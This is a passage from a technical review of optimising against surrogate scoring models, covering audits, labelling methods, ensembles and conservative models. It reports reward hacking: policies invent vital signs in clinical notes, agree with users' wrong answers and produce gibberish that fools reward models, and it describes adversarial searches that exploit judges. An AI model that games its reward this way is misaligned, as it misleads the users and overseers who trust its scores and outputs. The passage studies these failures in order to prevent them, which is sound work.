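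They also compared R² with an audit designed to predict regret. Each round of the audit uses two exact scores to check whether a fresh random candidate beats the winner of a separate pool by more than the tolerance. They ranked 432 surrogates by each measure and calculated how strongly each ranking correlated with the surrogates' actual regret in pools of 100. "Worse half" means that the surrogate was trained only on candidates with below-median exact scores.

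| Task | Training data | R² | Audit, 120 rounds | Audit, many more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Random | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | Worse half | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Breast cancer | Random | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Breast cancer | Worse half | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | Random | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | Worse half | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The audit's success is unsurprising because, as Ma and Zhao acknowledge, the audit nearly repeats the process whose result it predicts. The more useful finding is that R² was unreliable. It worked fairly well on the diabetes task but poorly on NAS-Bench-201, and an engineer couldn't have predicted the difference from the R² values alone.

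The audit can also save more exact scores than it uses. On NAS-Bench-201, a search for designs in the top 1% ran the exact model only on the design the surrogate ranked highest in each pool of 100. Finding 100 such designs took about a fourteenth as many exact scores as random search, including 200 to train the surrogate and 120 to audit it. A better search without a surrogate might have narrowed the gap.

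### Applying the audit to gradient ascent

These theorems cover selection from pools of independently drawn candidates. Ascent creates outputs that were never in the pool, so the Np limit on winner failures doesn't apply. Even if a random audit finds no overrated outputs, every ascent run could still end at one.

The count of 299 can still apply if each round of the audit is a complete gradient run. In each round, the engineer draws a new prompt and starting output, runs the ascent and chooses the final output using the settings and selection method planned for real use, and scores that output with the exact model. For sequential decisions, Ma and Zhao similarly treat a whole episode under one policy as a single evaluation.

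Scoring 299 steps of one run would not work, because those outputs are related and could share one flaw. If the engineer plans to keep the best of 20 runs per prompt, each of the 299 rounds needs 20 runs, for a total of 5,980 runs but still only 299 exact scores. The result applies only to the settings tested, so doubling the number of steps requires a new audit.

An audit of the surrogate is valid only until the engineer retrains it, because the new version may have different errors. The engineer could instead audit the whole procedure, including the retraining in each run, as long as every run starts with the same version of the surrogate.

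The surrogate's own scores can't be used to update an audit. Ma and Zhao give an example with two candidates whose exact scores are 0 and 1 but whose surrogate scores are 1 and 0. If a procedure counts surrogate scores as measurements, its confidence that the wrong candidate is better will rise to certainty without a single run of the exact model.

The guarantee also no longer applies if the kind of candidates changes, though in practice the damage may be gradual. On NAS-Bench-201, Ma and Zhao mixed more and more weak designs into the pools. The share of winners below the certified minimum first exceeded the guaranteed limit of 20% when the mix differed from the original by about a fifth. Repeating the 120-score audit on the new mix restored the guarantee in all 48 cases.

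### Which outputs to label when repairing a surrogate

Exact scores can also serve as training labels, but the best outputs for checking a surrogate aren't always the best for training it. In a simulation with 12,000 candidates, Ma and Zhao started with perfect predictions and inflated some of them. The surrogate passed their regret audit again after 50 to 530 corrections when they corrected the highest predictions first, but still failed after 6,400 when they corrected predictions at random.

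On a harder version of the task, however, surrogates trained from scratch needed 1,800 labels to reach the required standard when the labels always went to the candidates with the highest predictions, compared with 600 when they went to random candidates. Labelling the top-ranked candidates sometimes kept the search in a deceptively good region, so the surrogate never learned about the best one.

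#### Why labels on ordinary outputs miss rare errors

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study how to choose a small number of outputs to label before training a language model on a surrogate's scores. Their surrogate is a language-model judge rather than a distilled copy, and a more expensive reference stands in for the exact model. They label some outputs with the reference, use the labels to correct the judge, and train on the corrected judge's scores.

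Re-scoring a sample of outputs from the untrained model can miss errors that optimisation later exploits. If that model produces some overrated kind of output once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one, yet optimisation can make such outputs common. In one theory, training multiplies an output's probability by e^(β × score), where β is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If bad outputs begin with a total probability of 1%, the copy scores them 6 points above good ones, and β is 2, training raises their share to 99.9%.

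#### Envelope sampling

Their method, envelope sampling, chooses outputs that would become likely after training on some plausible corrected version of the surrogate. It assumes that the exact scores and the corrected scores both lie within a set distance of the current surrogate's scores. For each output, it finds the highest probability the output could reach through training on any scores within that distance. These probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, form the envelope.

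The reason for this choice is a limit on how far the final model can fall short of one trained directly on the exact scores, where both models pay a penalty for drifting from the original:

shortfall ≤ (β/2) × C × V

V is the variance of the corrected surrogate's remaining error over the distribution from which the engineer draws outputs to label. C is the largest ratio between the probability that a plausible trained model gives an output and the probability that the engineer draws that output. C is very large if training could make an output common that the engineer would almost never draw. Drawing from the envelope makes the worst-case C as small as possible.

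In practice, the engineer trains a model on the uncorrected surrogate, samples outputs from it, and keeps each one with a probability proportional to

w(s) = 1 / (s + (1 − s)e^(−βd))

where s is the trained model's probability of producing that output. In the simplest version, d is the most that the correction could change the difference between two outputs' scores. If e^(βd) = 10, an output with s = 0.5 has a weight of 1.8 and one with s = 0.01 has a weight of 9.2. The sample therefore comes from the places where optimisation leads, with extra weight on outputs that the trained model produces less often.

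Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a simple case with one good output and K bad ones, where the surrogate scores every bad output above the good one. The untrained model produces a bad output with probability ε. A label corrects only the output it belongs to, so every bad output needs its own. With K = 100 and ε = 0.01, covering all the bad outputs takes about 52,000 draws on average from the untrained model, but only about 520 when sampling evenly from all 101 outputs. With strong enough optimisation, the envelope needs at most about twice as many draws as even sampling. They prove that no sampling method can do fundamentally better.

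Real corrections usually generalise from one output to similar ones, so this case probably exaggerates the number of labels needed. But it shows why that number depends on ε for ordinary outputs but not for the envelope.

#### Clinical notes with invented vital signs

In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. The surrogate was an 8-billion-parameter judge that scored the notes for completeness. Because its rubric rewarded recording vital signs, it overrated notes with invented ones. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the vital signs were normal, but the judge gave full marks to a note that listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and other exact figures.

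GPT-5.6 Terra, a much stronger model, served as the reference. The team labelled eight notes, and another model used the labels to rewrite the judge's rubric. The team then trained the note-writing model on the new rubric's scores for 128 updates, with three random seeds.

| Measure | Untrained model | Eight ordinary notes labelled | Eight envelope notes labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
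| Quality according to the reference (0 to 1) | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Completeness according to the original judge (0 to 1) | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

The original judge's score rose in both cases, and rose more in the one where the notes got worse. The difference in quality between the two trained models was 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. The difference in how often they invented vital signs is less certain, with an interval from about 5 to 41 percentage points, because one of the three seeds produced 26 of the 38 bad notes.

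The explanation that ordinary labels miss the error doesn't fully fit the published rubrics from one seed. The rubric based on ordinary notes warned against inventing unstated vital signs, but its general rule for a limited false claim only capped that section at half marks. The rubric based on envelope notes gave zero for any invented set of figures. Labelling more serious examples may have helped mainly by producing a harsher penalty.

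#### Agreeing with a user's wrong answer

A second experiment removes that complication, because each label replaces the surrogate's score with the correct one. A 27-billion-parameter model chose between the right answer to a trivia question and a wrong answer the user had suggested. The surrogate rewarded agreement with the user. The team calculated the exact effect of training instead of running it.

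The untrained model answered 3.1% of 58 questions wrongly, and optimisation against the uncorrected surrogate raised this error rate to 37.7%. When the surrogate was corrected with 256 labels on the untrained model's ordinary answers, the error rate was still 33.5%, compared with 2.1% when it was corrected with 256 envelope labels. Labelling every right and wrong answer took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the untrained model.

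#### Labelling the optimised model's own outputs

A simpler approach is to label the optimised model's outputs without the extra weighting. On the trivia questions, this reduced the error rate to 4.8% after 256 labels, not far behind the envelope. On the clinical notes, it did at least as well as the envelope. After 64 updates, 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for ordinary labels. The simpler approach and the envelope also shared 17 of their 24 labelled notes, so most of the benefit in that experiment came from labelling the optimised model's outputs rather than from the weighting.

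The weighting matters more when the surrogate overrates some bad outputs much more than others. In a simulation with four bad outputs that the surrogate scored at 8, 5, 3 and 1.5, the optimised model concentrated on the one scored 8. Labelling that model's outputs corrected only that error and left most of the shortfall, while 64 envelope labels removed nearly all of it.

Gradient ascent on single outputs doesn't assign them probabilities, so an engineer can't calculate these weights. The closest equivalent is to label the final outputs of runs from many different starts. If these outputs all share one flaw, it would make sense to label some outputs from earlier steps too, or to correct the surrogate and run the ascent again to see which flaw appears next. Nobody has tested this version. Any corrected surrogate is a new one, so it needs its own audit with fresh runs.

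## Warning signs when the exact model cannot be run

An engineer may lose access to the exact model after training the surrogate, or each exact score may require weeks of laboratory work. Drug designers often face this problem when they search for molecules that a trained model predicts will be active. Many of these molecules are inactive when tested. The drug-discovery company Iktos, in *Molecular assays simulator to unravel predictors hacking in goal directed molecular generations* (2023), blames these failures mostly on over-optimising the predicted scores.

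Several checks need no new exact scores, and most of them compare surrogates with one another. Suppose an engineer trains several surrogates of the same exact model. The score from surrogate i is

Sᵢ = R + C + Pᵢ

where C is the error that all the surrogates share and Pᵢ is the individual error of surrogate i. For any output, two surrogates' scores differ by

S₁ − S₂ = P₁ − P₂

Subtracting one surrogate's score from another's on the same input cancels the exact score and leaves the difference between their errors, so the engineer can calculate that difference without running the exact model. Any error the surrogates share also cancels, so the engineer can't detect it by comparing them.

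### Control scores

In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (2019), Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues tested searches for molecules that act on one of three proteins. For each protein, they split the known molecules into two random halves and trained three classifiers to predict activity:

- The optimisation score comes from a classifier trained on the first half. The search tries to raise this score.
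- The model control score comes from a classifier trained on the same half with a different random seed.
- The data control score comes from a classifier trained on the other half.

The search never uses the control scores. If the model control score lags behind the optimisation score, the search has probably found quirks of one particular classifier. If only the data control score lags, the more likely cause is chance patterns in the first half of the data, which both classifiers trained on that half have learned. If all three scores rise together, either the molecules are improving or the classifiers share an error.

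For all three proteins and all three search algorithms, the optimisation score rose well above both control scores, which sometimes fell. Heidenreich reports in *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation* that the gap was larger for the data control score. Renz and colleagues suggest stopping the search when the control scores stop rising.

The method needs a second set of labelled data, which leaves less for training the surrogate that the search uses. An engineer distilling a reward model can avoid this by collecting extra exact scores while the exact model is still available. They also shouldn't use the control score to choose between runs, because the optimiser's curse would then inflate it too.

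#### Disagreement before the search begins

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) argue in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* that the search may not have caused the gap between optimisation and control scores. They held out a tenth of the molecules, retrained the classifiers on the rest, and found that the classifiers' scores already differed on the held-out molecules. For the protein EGFR, the held-out molecules with the highest optimisation scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data control scores below 0.2.

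They then estimated what control scores to expect if the search did nothing but find molecules with high optimisation scores. For each molecule in a run, they drew control scores at random from ordinary molecules with similar optimisation scores. The control scores in the actual runs did not fall below the resulting 95% range. The earlier control that compares optimised outputs with ordinary samples that have equal surrogate scores uses the same idea.

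The test is weak because the EGFR data contain only 842 molecules, 40 of them active. A tenth of that is about 84 molecules, perhaps four of them active, although the team added structural variants to get smoother estimates. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that the searches may still have exploited the classifiers' biases.

In two new experiments, the classifiers agreed at the start and the gap almost disappeared. One used larger random forests with less detailed trees. The other paired similar molecules and put one from each pair in each half of the data. Pairing makes the halves more alike, so the classifiers may share more errors, which would make the data control score a less sensitive test. Both experiments also started the search from molecules similar to the training data, so it is unclear which change narrowed the gap.

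Their criticism affects the explanation for the disagreement between scores more than its use as a warning sign. If ordinary molecules with an optimisation score of 0.55 have control scores of 0.2, the optimisation score is unreliable at that level, whether or not the search made it worse. An engineer should measure the disagreement on held-out outputs before the run and attribute only the extra disagreement to the search.

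Even when the classifiers agreed, some searches produced structures that no chemist would pursue. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* recommends building basic chemical rules into the score, such as permitted property ranges and filters for undesirable fragments.

### Optimising a lower estimate

An engineer can use the extra surrogates in the search instead of keeping them as controls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores from an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task: the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where a larger λ penalizes disagreement more.

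In this invented example, three surrogates score three outputs, and λ is 0.5:

| Output | Surrogate scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5, 6, 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.92 | 6 |
| B | 4.5, 6, 9 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 5 |
| C | 7.5, 8, 8.5 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 7.92 | 4 |

Between A and B, the mean ranks B higher because one surrogate scores it far too high. The lowest score and the variance penalty both rank A higher, and A is the better output. If C is also available, all three rules rank it first, because the surrogates agree on a score that is far too high.

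Taking the lowest of several surrogates' scores, or penalizing their variance, requires the surrogates to share a common scale. Pairwise training leaves an arbitrary constant in each surrogate's scores for a given prompt, so the lowest score may come from the surrogate with the lowest constant. A variance penalty also depends on the unit, because doubling every score quadruples the variance.

Averaging surrogates helps gradient ascent directly by shrinking the part of the gradient that comes from their individual errors. If those errors have unrelated gradients of similar length, averaging k surrogates divides the expected squared length of that part by k. Averaging does not reduce the gradient of the error that the surrogates share.

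Suppose five surrogates in the earlier two-coordinate example have slopes in v of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.4. Their mean slope is 0.02, so after 20 steps of ascent on the mean score, v is only 0.04 and the exact score is 0.998. Ascent on the single surrogate with a slope of 0.5 gave an exact score of about 0. Using the lowest of the five scores penalizes any move of v away from zero, even though no surrogate learned such a penalty. If all five slopes were 0.5, the ensemble would fail in the same way as the single surrogate.

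Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five small reward models trained on a larger model's preferences. All five used the same data and differed only in their random seeds. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 answers, the exact score did not decline when they chose answers by the lowest of the five scores, or by the mean minus a penalty for variance. It did decline when they chose answers by the mean alone and a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

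In reinforcement learning, both cautious rules reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented the decline. With a single surrogate, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final exact score.

### When surrogates share their errors

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found more serious failures using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model for each task. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had similar accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on two of the three tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 candidates was best.

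Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked best. When the largest of these reward models chose among sampled summaries, a bigger reward model scored the chosen summary above an ordinary one in 90% of cases, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single models. The bigger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of their errors. In reinforcement learning, a separately trained language-model judge detected more exploitation than the bigger reward model did.

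Even the most varied ensembles had errors in common. After an assistant was trained to be helpful, about 50% of its answers were written as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Training on summary quality doubled the length of the summaries, and training on factual accuracy made them shorter and removed numbers. Every ensemble member rewarded these changes, so their scores gave no warning.

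Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but understate it far from the training data, where the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This could also happen with distilled surrogates, especially if they all learn from the same scores from the exact model. However, if the exact model also scores lists higher, for example, a surrogate that rewards them is copying it correctly.

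Separate pretraining takes a lot of compute, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that even ordinary ensembles need extra memory and compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces these requirements by giving one network several final layers and using the lowest score. But these surrogates share almost all their features, so they probably share many errors too. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of separately adapted networks resisted exploitation better than ensembles that varied only the final layer.

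### Searching for overrated outputs

Engineers can also look for disagreement deliberately. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low. It earned

S₁ − λS₂

whenever S₁ was above the average for ordinary answers to the prompt. They usually set λ above 1, so that a low second score mattered more than a high first one. With equal weights, the search can succeed by finding good answers that the two models merely disagree about how much to praise. Removing the unequal weights cut the success rate from 93% to 16%.

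An answer counted as a success when the target model scored it above average but the exact model, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, scored it nearly two standard deviations below average. Ordinary over-optimisation found such answers for about 1% of held-out prompts, while the deliberate search found them for all 128. The team also attacked three leading reward models. Human judges confirmed that the target had preferred the worse answer in 79% to 100% of the cases they checked. One model rewarded answers that repeated the prompt, another rewarded gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third rewarded text without punctuation.

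Across ordinary answers, the disagreement's correlation with the exact score was −0.05, so it was almost no guide to quality. Across the answers from the deliberate search, where disagreement was much larger, the correlation was −0.70. A very large disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but penalizing every small one may mostly add noise.

To repair the target model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these answers to its training data, each marked as worse than an ordinary answer. This required no new human labels, but a label will be wrong whenever the second reward model, rather than the target, made the mistake. After two rounds, reinforcement learning could run for two to three times as many steps before quality declined, and the procedure took three times as much compute. They note that the search can miss answers that all the reward models overrate.

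### Conservative objective models

Conservative objective models, which learn to give lower scores to the points that gradient ascent reaches, need only one surrogate. In each round of training, the engineer takes training designs x₀, runs T steps of ascent on the current surrogate to reach x_T, and updates the surrogate to reduce

½ × mean of (S(x₀) − R(x₀))² + α × [mean S(x_T) − mean S(x₀)]

The exact scores R(x₀) are already in the training data. The bracketed term is the mean gain the surrogate predicts from ascent, so the rule penalises large predicted gains, whether or not they are real. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* adjusts α automatically to keep this gain below a fixed limit, which is 0.5 on normalised scores for continuous designs. The final search uses 50 steps, the same number as in training, because the surrogate may still overrate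 designs further away.

A linear surrogate shows where the penalty has most effect. If the ascent moves designs by an average distance d along some coordinate, and the coordinates are uncorrelated, the penalty lowers the surrogate's slope there by

αd / (variance of that coordinate in the training data)

In the two-coordinate example, the variance is about 0.083 for u and 0.01 for v, so for equal moves the penalty changes the slope in v about eight times as much as the slope in u. This helps when the slope in v is an error, but the penalty would remove a real improvement in v just as readily.

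The paper proves that, with a large enough α and some simplifying assumptions about the network, the surrogate's average score at the points ascent reaches is no higher than the exact model's average at those points. But if α is too large, the search can't leave the training data.

The benchmark results include both the benefits and the costs. These are median exact scores for 128 final designs, averaged over eight runs:

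| Task | Best training design | One ordinary surrogate | Ensemble mean | Ensemble minimum | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.187 | 0.185 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.748 | 0.746 | 0.885 |
| Hopping-robot controller | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.243 | 0.222 | 0.375 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.469 | 0.471 | 0.386 |
| DNA sequence, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.616 | 0.645 | 0.497 |

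All the methods in the table used gradient ascent on the designs themselves, so these results are more relevant here than those from language models. Ensembles helped on the three robot tasks, but the conservative model helped far more. On the superconductor and DNA tasks, where ordinary ascent already worked, the conservative model lost much of the gain. Its median superconductor design was slightly worse than the best training design.

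The conservative model had the highest average across seven tasks for the best of the 128 designs, at 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the ensemble mean, 0.829 for the ensemble minimum and 0.750 for one ordinary surrogate. Its exact scores also stayed high as the number of steps increased, while the ordinary surrogate's soon fell. This is useful when nobody can run the exact model to decide when to stop. But without exact scores, an engineer can't tell in advance whether a task is more like Ant, where caution helps, or Superconductor, where it gives up real gains.

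### Distance from the training data

*ROOT* (Dao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) points out that surrogates can become less accurate as the search moves away from the data, especially when the data are sparse or biased. An engineer can measure how far an output is from the data without exact scores, for instance by calculating its distance from the nearest training output or how many standard deviations it is from the training mean.

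Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the internal features that a reward model computes for ordinary answers. The prediction error tends to be larger for unusual answers, so it serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. They subtract a multiple of this error from the reward before choosing the best of n answers.

They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of candidates and at 512 candidates:

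| Selection rule | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best | BIG-Bench Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the damage from choosing among many candidates. But on BIG-Bench Hard, choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model worked best, so the reward model may have been a poor measure of answer quality on those tasks.

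Yu and colleagues criticise methods that keep the whole distribution of chosen answers close to the original one, because they can reject better answers that are slightly unusual. Their own penalty can also reject good answers that have unfamiliar features. They tested it only on selection, and gradient ascent on the penalised score could move toward unusual outputs whose features the small network happens to predict well.

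An output's distance from the training mean does not prove that it exploits the surrogate's errors. In the two-coordinate example, the surrogate error is 0.5v + v², so it is zero at u = 3, v = 0, even though that output is almost nine standard deviations from the training mean. The error is 0.5 at u = 0.5, v = 0.5, which is only five standard deviations away.

Outputs that stay close to known data can also exploit a model's errors. In the molecule experiments, the search moved towards the active molecules in the first half of the data, which the optimised classifier had trained on, while the control scores lagged behind. Adversarial examples likewise stay close to ordinary images.

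Results depend heavily on how the engineer measures distance. Yu and colleagues reached 81.0% accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates when they predicted the reward model's features, but at most 74.9% when they predicted those of a random network. Simple measurements can also help. The ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments missed the growing number of lists and the longer summaries, but plotting either against the training step would have shown the change. Someone would still have to judge whether the new outputs were worse. If a few exact scores are available, the engineer can use them to compare outputs that trigger a warning with outputs from the same run that don't.

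## What agreement with the exact model does not show

When re-scoring with the exact model shows the full gain that the surrogate measured, the surrogate stayed accurate on the outputs that the optimiser found. Those outputs may still be no better than before, because the exact model only approximates what people want.

### The gain in three parts

Write Q(x) for how well an output meets the intended goal, on the same scale as the exact score. Nobody can observe Q directly, but it helps to think of it as the average rating that careful, well-informed people would give. The exact model's own error is

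F(x) = R(x) − Q(x)

Since S = Q + F + E, the claimed gain is

S(x_T) − S(x₀) = [Q(x_T) − Q(x₀)] + [F(x_T) − F(x₀)] + [E(x_T) − E(x₀)]

Re-scoring gives the engineer the last bracket and the sum of the first two. No number of exact scores can separate those two.

In these invented examples, all three scores start at 5:

| Run | Final surrogate score | Final exact score | Final quality | Realised fraction |
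|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8.8 | 4 | 0.95 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 7 | −0.33 |

Run A made the output 1 point worse but would pass almost any re-scoring test, because the exact model's error rose by 4.8. Run B would fail such a test even though it improved the output by 2 points. This could happen if the exact model scores short answers too low and the surrogate does not reproduce this error. The optimiser then shortens the answer, which improves it and lowers only the exact score.

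Ascent also tends to raise the exact model's error, F, for the same reason it tends to raise the surrogate's. With a perfect surrogate, ∇S = ∇Q + ∇F, so a small step changes F by about η(|∇F|² + ∇Q·∇F). Suppose the flaw in the two-coordinate example is in the exact model and the surrogate copies it exactly, so that Q = 2u − u² − v² and R = S = 2u − u² + 0.5v. By step 20, both scores have reached 1.5 and quality is back to 0, but the two lines in the gap curve are identical and the realised fraction is 1 at every step.

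A perfect copy can even make the exact model's errors easier to find. If the exact model is a judge that writes its verdicts as text, it has no gradient, and an optimiser can only find its errors by trying outputs, whereas an accurate differentiable copy supplies a gradient that leads towards those errors.

### Errors in leading reward models

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched for meaningless text that reward models score highly. Their main target ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. They compared the gibberish with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts and with random tokens. The table gives mean scores, which are comparable only within a column:

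| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Gibberish from the first search | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Gibberish from the second search | 43.78 | 14.81 |

Between 93% and 100% of the gibberish texts outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random tokens almost never did, so the high scores came from the search and not just from the models overrating unfamiliar text. However, the search had no penalty for drifting away from ordinary language, so the experiment shows that such errors exist but not how often an ordinary run would reach them.

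*On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG* (Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in image compression. VMAF NEG is a version of Netflix's quality metric that is supposed to be harder to game. The team used a differentiable implementation of the metric rather than a surrogate, so there was no surrogate error. In three neural image compressors, they tuned only the decoder, which rebuilds the picture, to raise the VMAF NEG score. They also measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as pixel error grows.

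| Compressor | VMAF NEG before | VMAF NEG after | PSNR before (dB) | PSNR after (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng2020 | 79.78 | 85.10 | 31.55 | 13.86 |
| Mbt2018 | 78.75 | 82.03 | 31.68 | 20.91 |
| TCM | 87.23 | 89.88 | 35.20 | 13.61 |

For Cheng2020, the fall in PSNR corresponds to a roughly 60-fold increase in squared pixel error. The published sample pictures had visible faults, including horizontal lines and checkerboard patterns. PSNR is a crude guide to how a picture looks, and it can fall modestly even when the picture improves. The team ran no study with viewers, so the size of the loss in visual quality is unknown.

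Tuning the encoder instead raised VMAF NEG by 2 to 4 points and lowered PSNR by only 2 to 3 dB. A fixed decoder probably limits which pictures the optimiser can produce, so the optimiser can exploit fewer of the metric's errors.

In *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025) report the closest case to gradient ascent on individual outputs. They steered an image generator with the gradient of a vision-language model's answer to a yes/no question. When the question was whether an analogue clock showed 4:45, the resulting image had "4:45" written on the clock face, but the hands did not show that time. They got the right picture by asking three questions, one about each hand. Longer, more explicit questions also helped, but became unreliable once they had to rule out four or more loopholes.

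The exact model can also be exploited. Bukharin and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the exact model in one experiment, and in another they successfully attacked it and two other leading models.

### When a surrogate copies these errors

*Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that a student model trained to match a teacher's outputs takes on the teacher's systematic errors. A surrogate copies a particular error only if the error affects the outputs it is trained on and follows a pattern it can learn.

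Yue and Vance (2026) show how much the pattern matters in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They trained language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using other language models as judges to provide the reward. The trained models were learning to answer questions, not to copy a scorer, but both kinds of model have to generalise from scored examples.

One grader accepted 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern the model could learn. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers on the training questions, but only 35–36% on new questions, about what chance would give. In a training set of 750 questions, another grader, a judge model, rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. The trained model then refused to name 98% of such capitals on new questions, although it had known them all before training.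 In a separate test with a more lenient grader, changing only the verdicts on those 12 answers raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

A surrogate is therefore likely to copy an error that affects a whole category of ordinary outputs. For example, *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes an image generator tuned on the reward model HPSv3. When asked for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the generator added an unrequested person, and the image still scored highly. If HPSv3 generally overrates pictures of people, a surrogate trained on its scores could easily learn to do the same.

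The gibberish errors are less likely to carry over to the surrogate. Its training data would contain nothing similar, and in one set of tests by Zhang and colleagues, removing the last eighth of each text lowered the mean score from above 30 to about 7. A surrogate can also fail to reproduce a flaw because it can't detect the relevant detail, which may be why the earlier surrogate runs avoided the noise that appeared with ImageReward's own gradient. But a surrogate that lacks the exact model's errors in some region will often have different errors there.

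A surrogate may also exaggerate an error that it copies from the exact model. Some of Yue and Vance's trained models refused most of the former-state capitals that their own judge would have accepted. If a surrogate did something similar, re-scoring with the exact model would reveal the exaggeration, which is the surrogate's own error, but not the original error that it copied.

Refreshing the surrogate can even add errors of this kind. If the search finds something that the exact model overrates, the next refresh trains the surrogate to overrate it too.

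### Checking against the intended goal

#### Human comparison

The most direct check is to show people the starting and final outputs for the same prompt, in random order and without labels, and ask which is better. Volunteers in the earlier image compression study provided this kind of evidence that training on VMAF had improved the pictures.

It takes many comparisons to detect a small effect. If each comparison uses a different prompt and allows no ties, detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% probability takes about 780 comparisons, and detecting one of 52% takes about 4,900.

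Asking people for one overall judgment can also hide trade-offs between aspects of an image. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) had people judge aesthetics, quality and fit to the prompt separately. It reports that tuning for PickScore tended to reduce image quality, and tuning for legible text slightly reduced aesthetics.

People can also miss faults. Without the transcript, someone reading the clinical notes described earlier couldn't tell invented vital signs from real ones. If an optimiser raises a score by making answers look right, those answers may also win human comparisons for the same reason.

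#### A scorer built on different data

A second scoring model costs less than a panel of people, and it helps when its errors differ from the exact model's. Sabour and colleagues used one model to guide the search and another to score the benchmark images. The share of images that the second model rated as meeting the benchmark's criteria rose from 58% to 76%, so the average gain didn't depend on flaws specific to the first model.

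Bukharin and colleagues tested answers that fooled one leading reward model on the others and found little or no transfer. This is encouraging, but their search looked for answers that another model scored low, which makes transfer less likely. The choice of second scorer also mattered a lot. People confirmed 83% of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures, one language-model judge confirmed 71%, and another, with 405 billion parameters, confirmed only 24%.

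Scorers from different developers can share errors. When one of Yue and Vance's judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually rejected it too. Models trained with a majority vote of five judges still refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they knew. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that discarding outputs on which judges disagree could also remove cases where one judge correctly spots a safety problem that the others miss.

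#### Measures outside the objective

Reward models for images usually measure one aspect of quality, such as visual appeal or fit to the prompt, according to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026). An engineer who optimises one aspect can track the others, along with simple properties such as colour saturation or answer length. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a generator's score on the reward model HPSv2 kept rising after image quality collapsed around step 160. The images were severely oversaturated, and a plot of saturation would probably have shown this.

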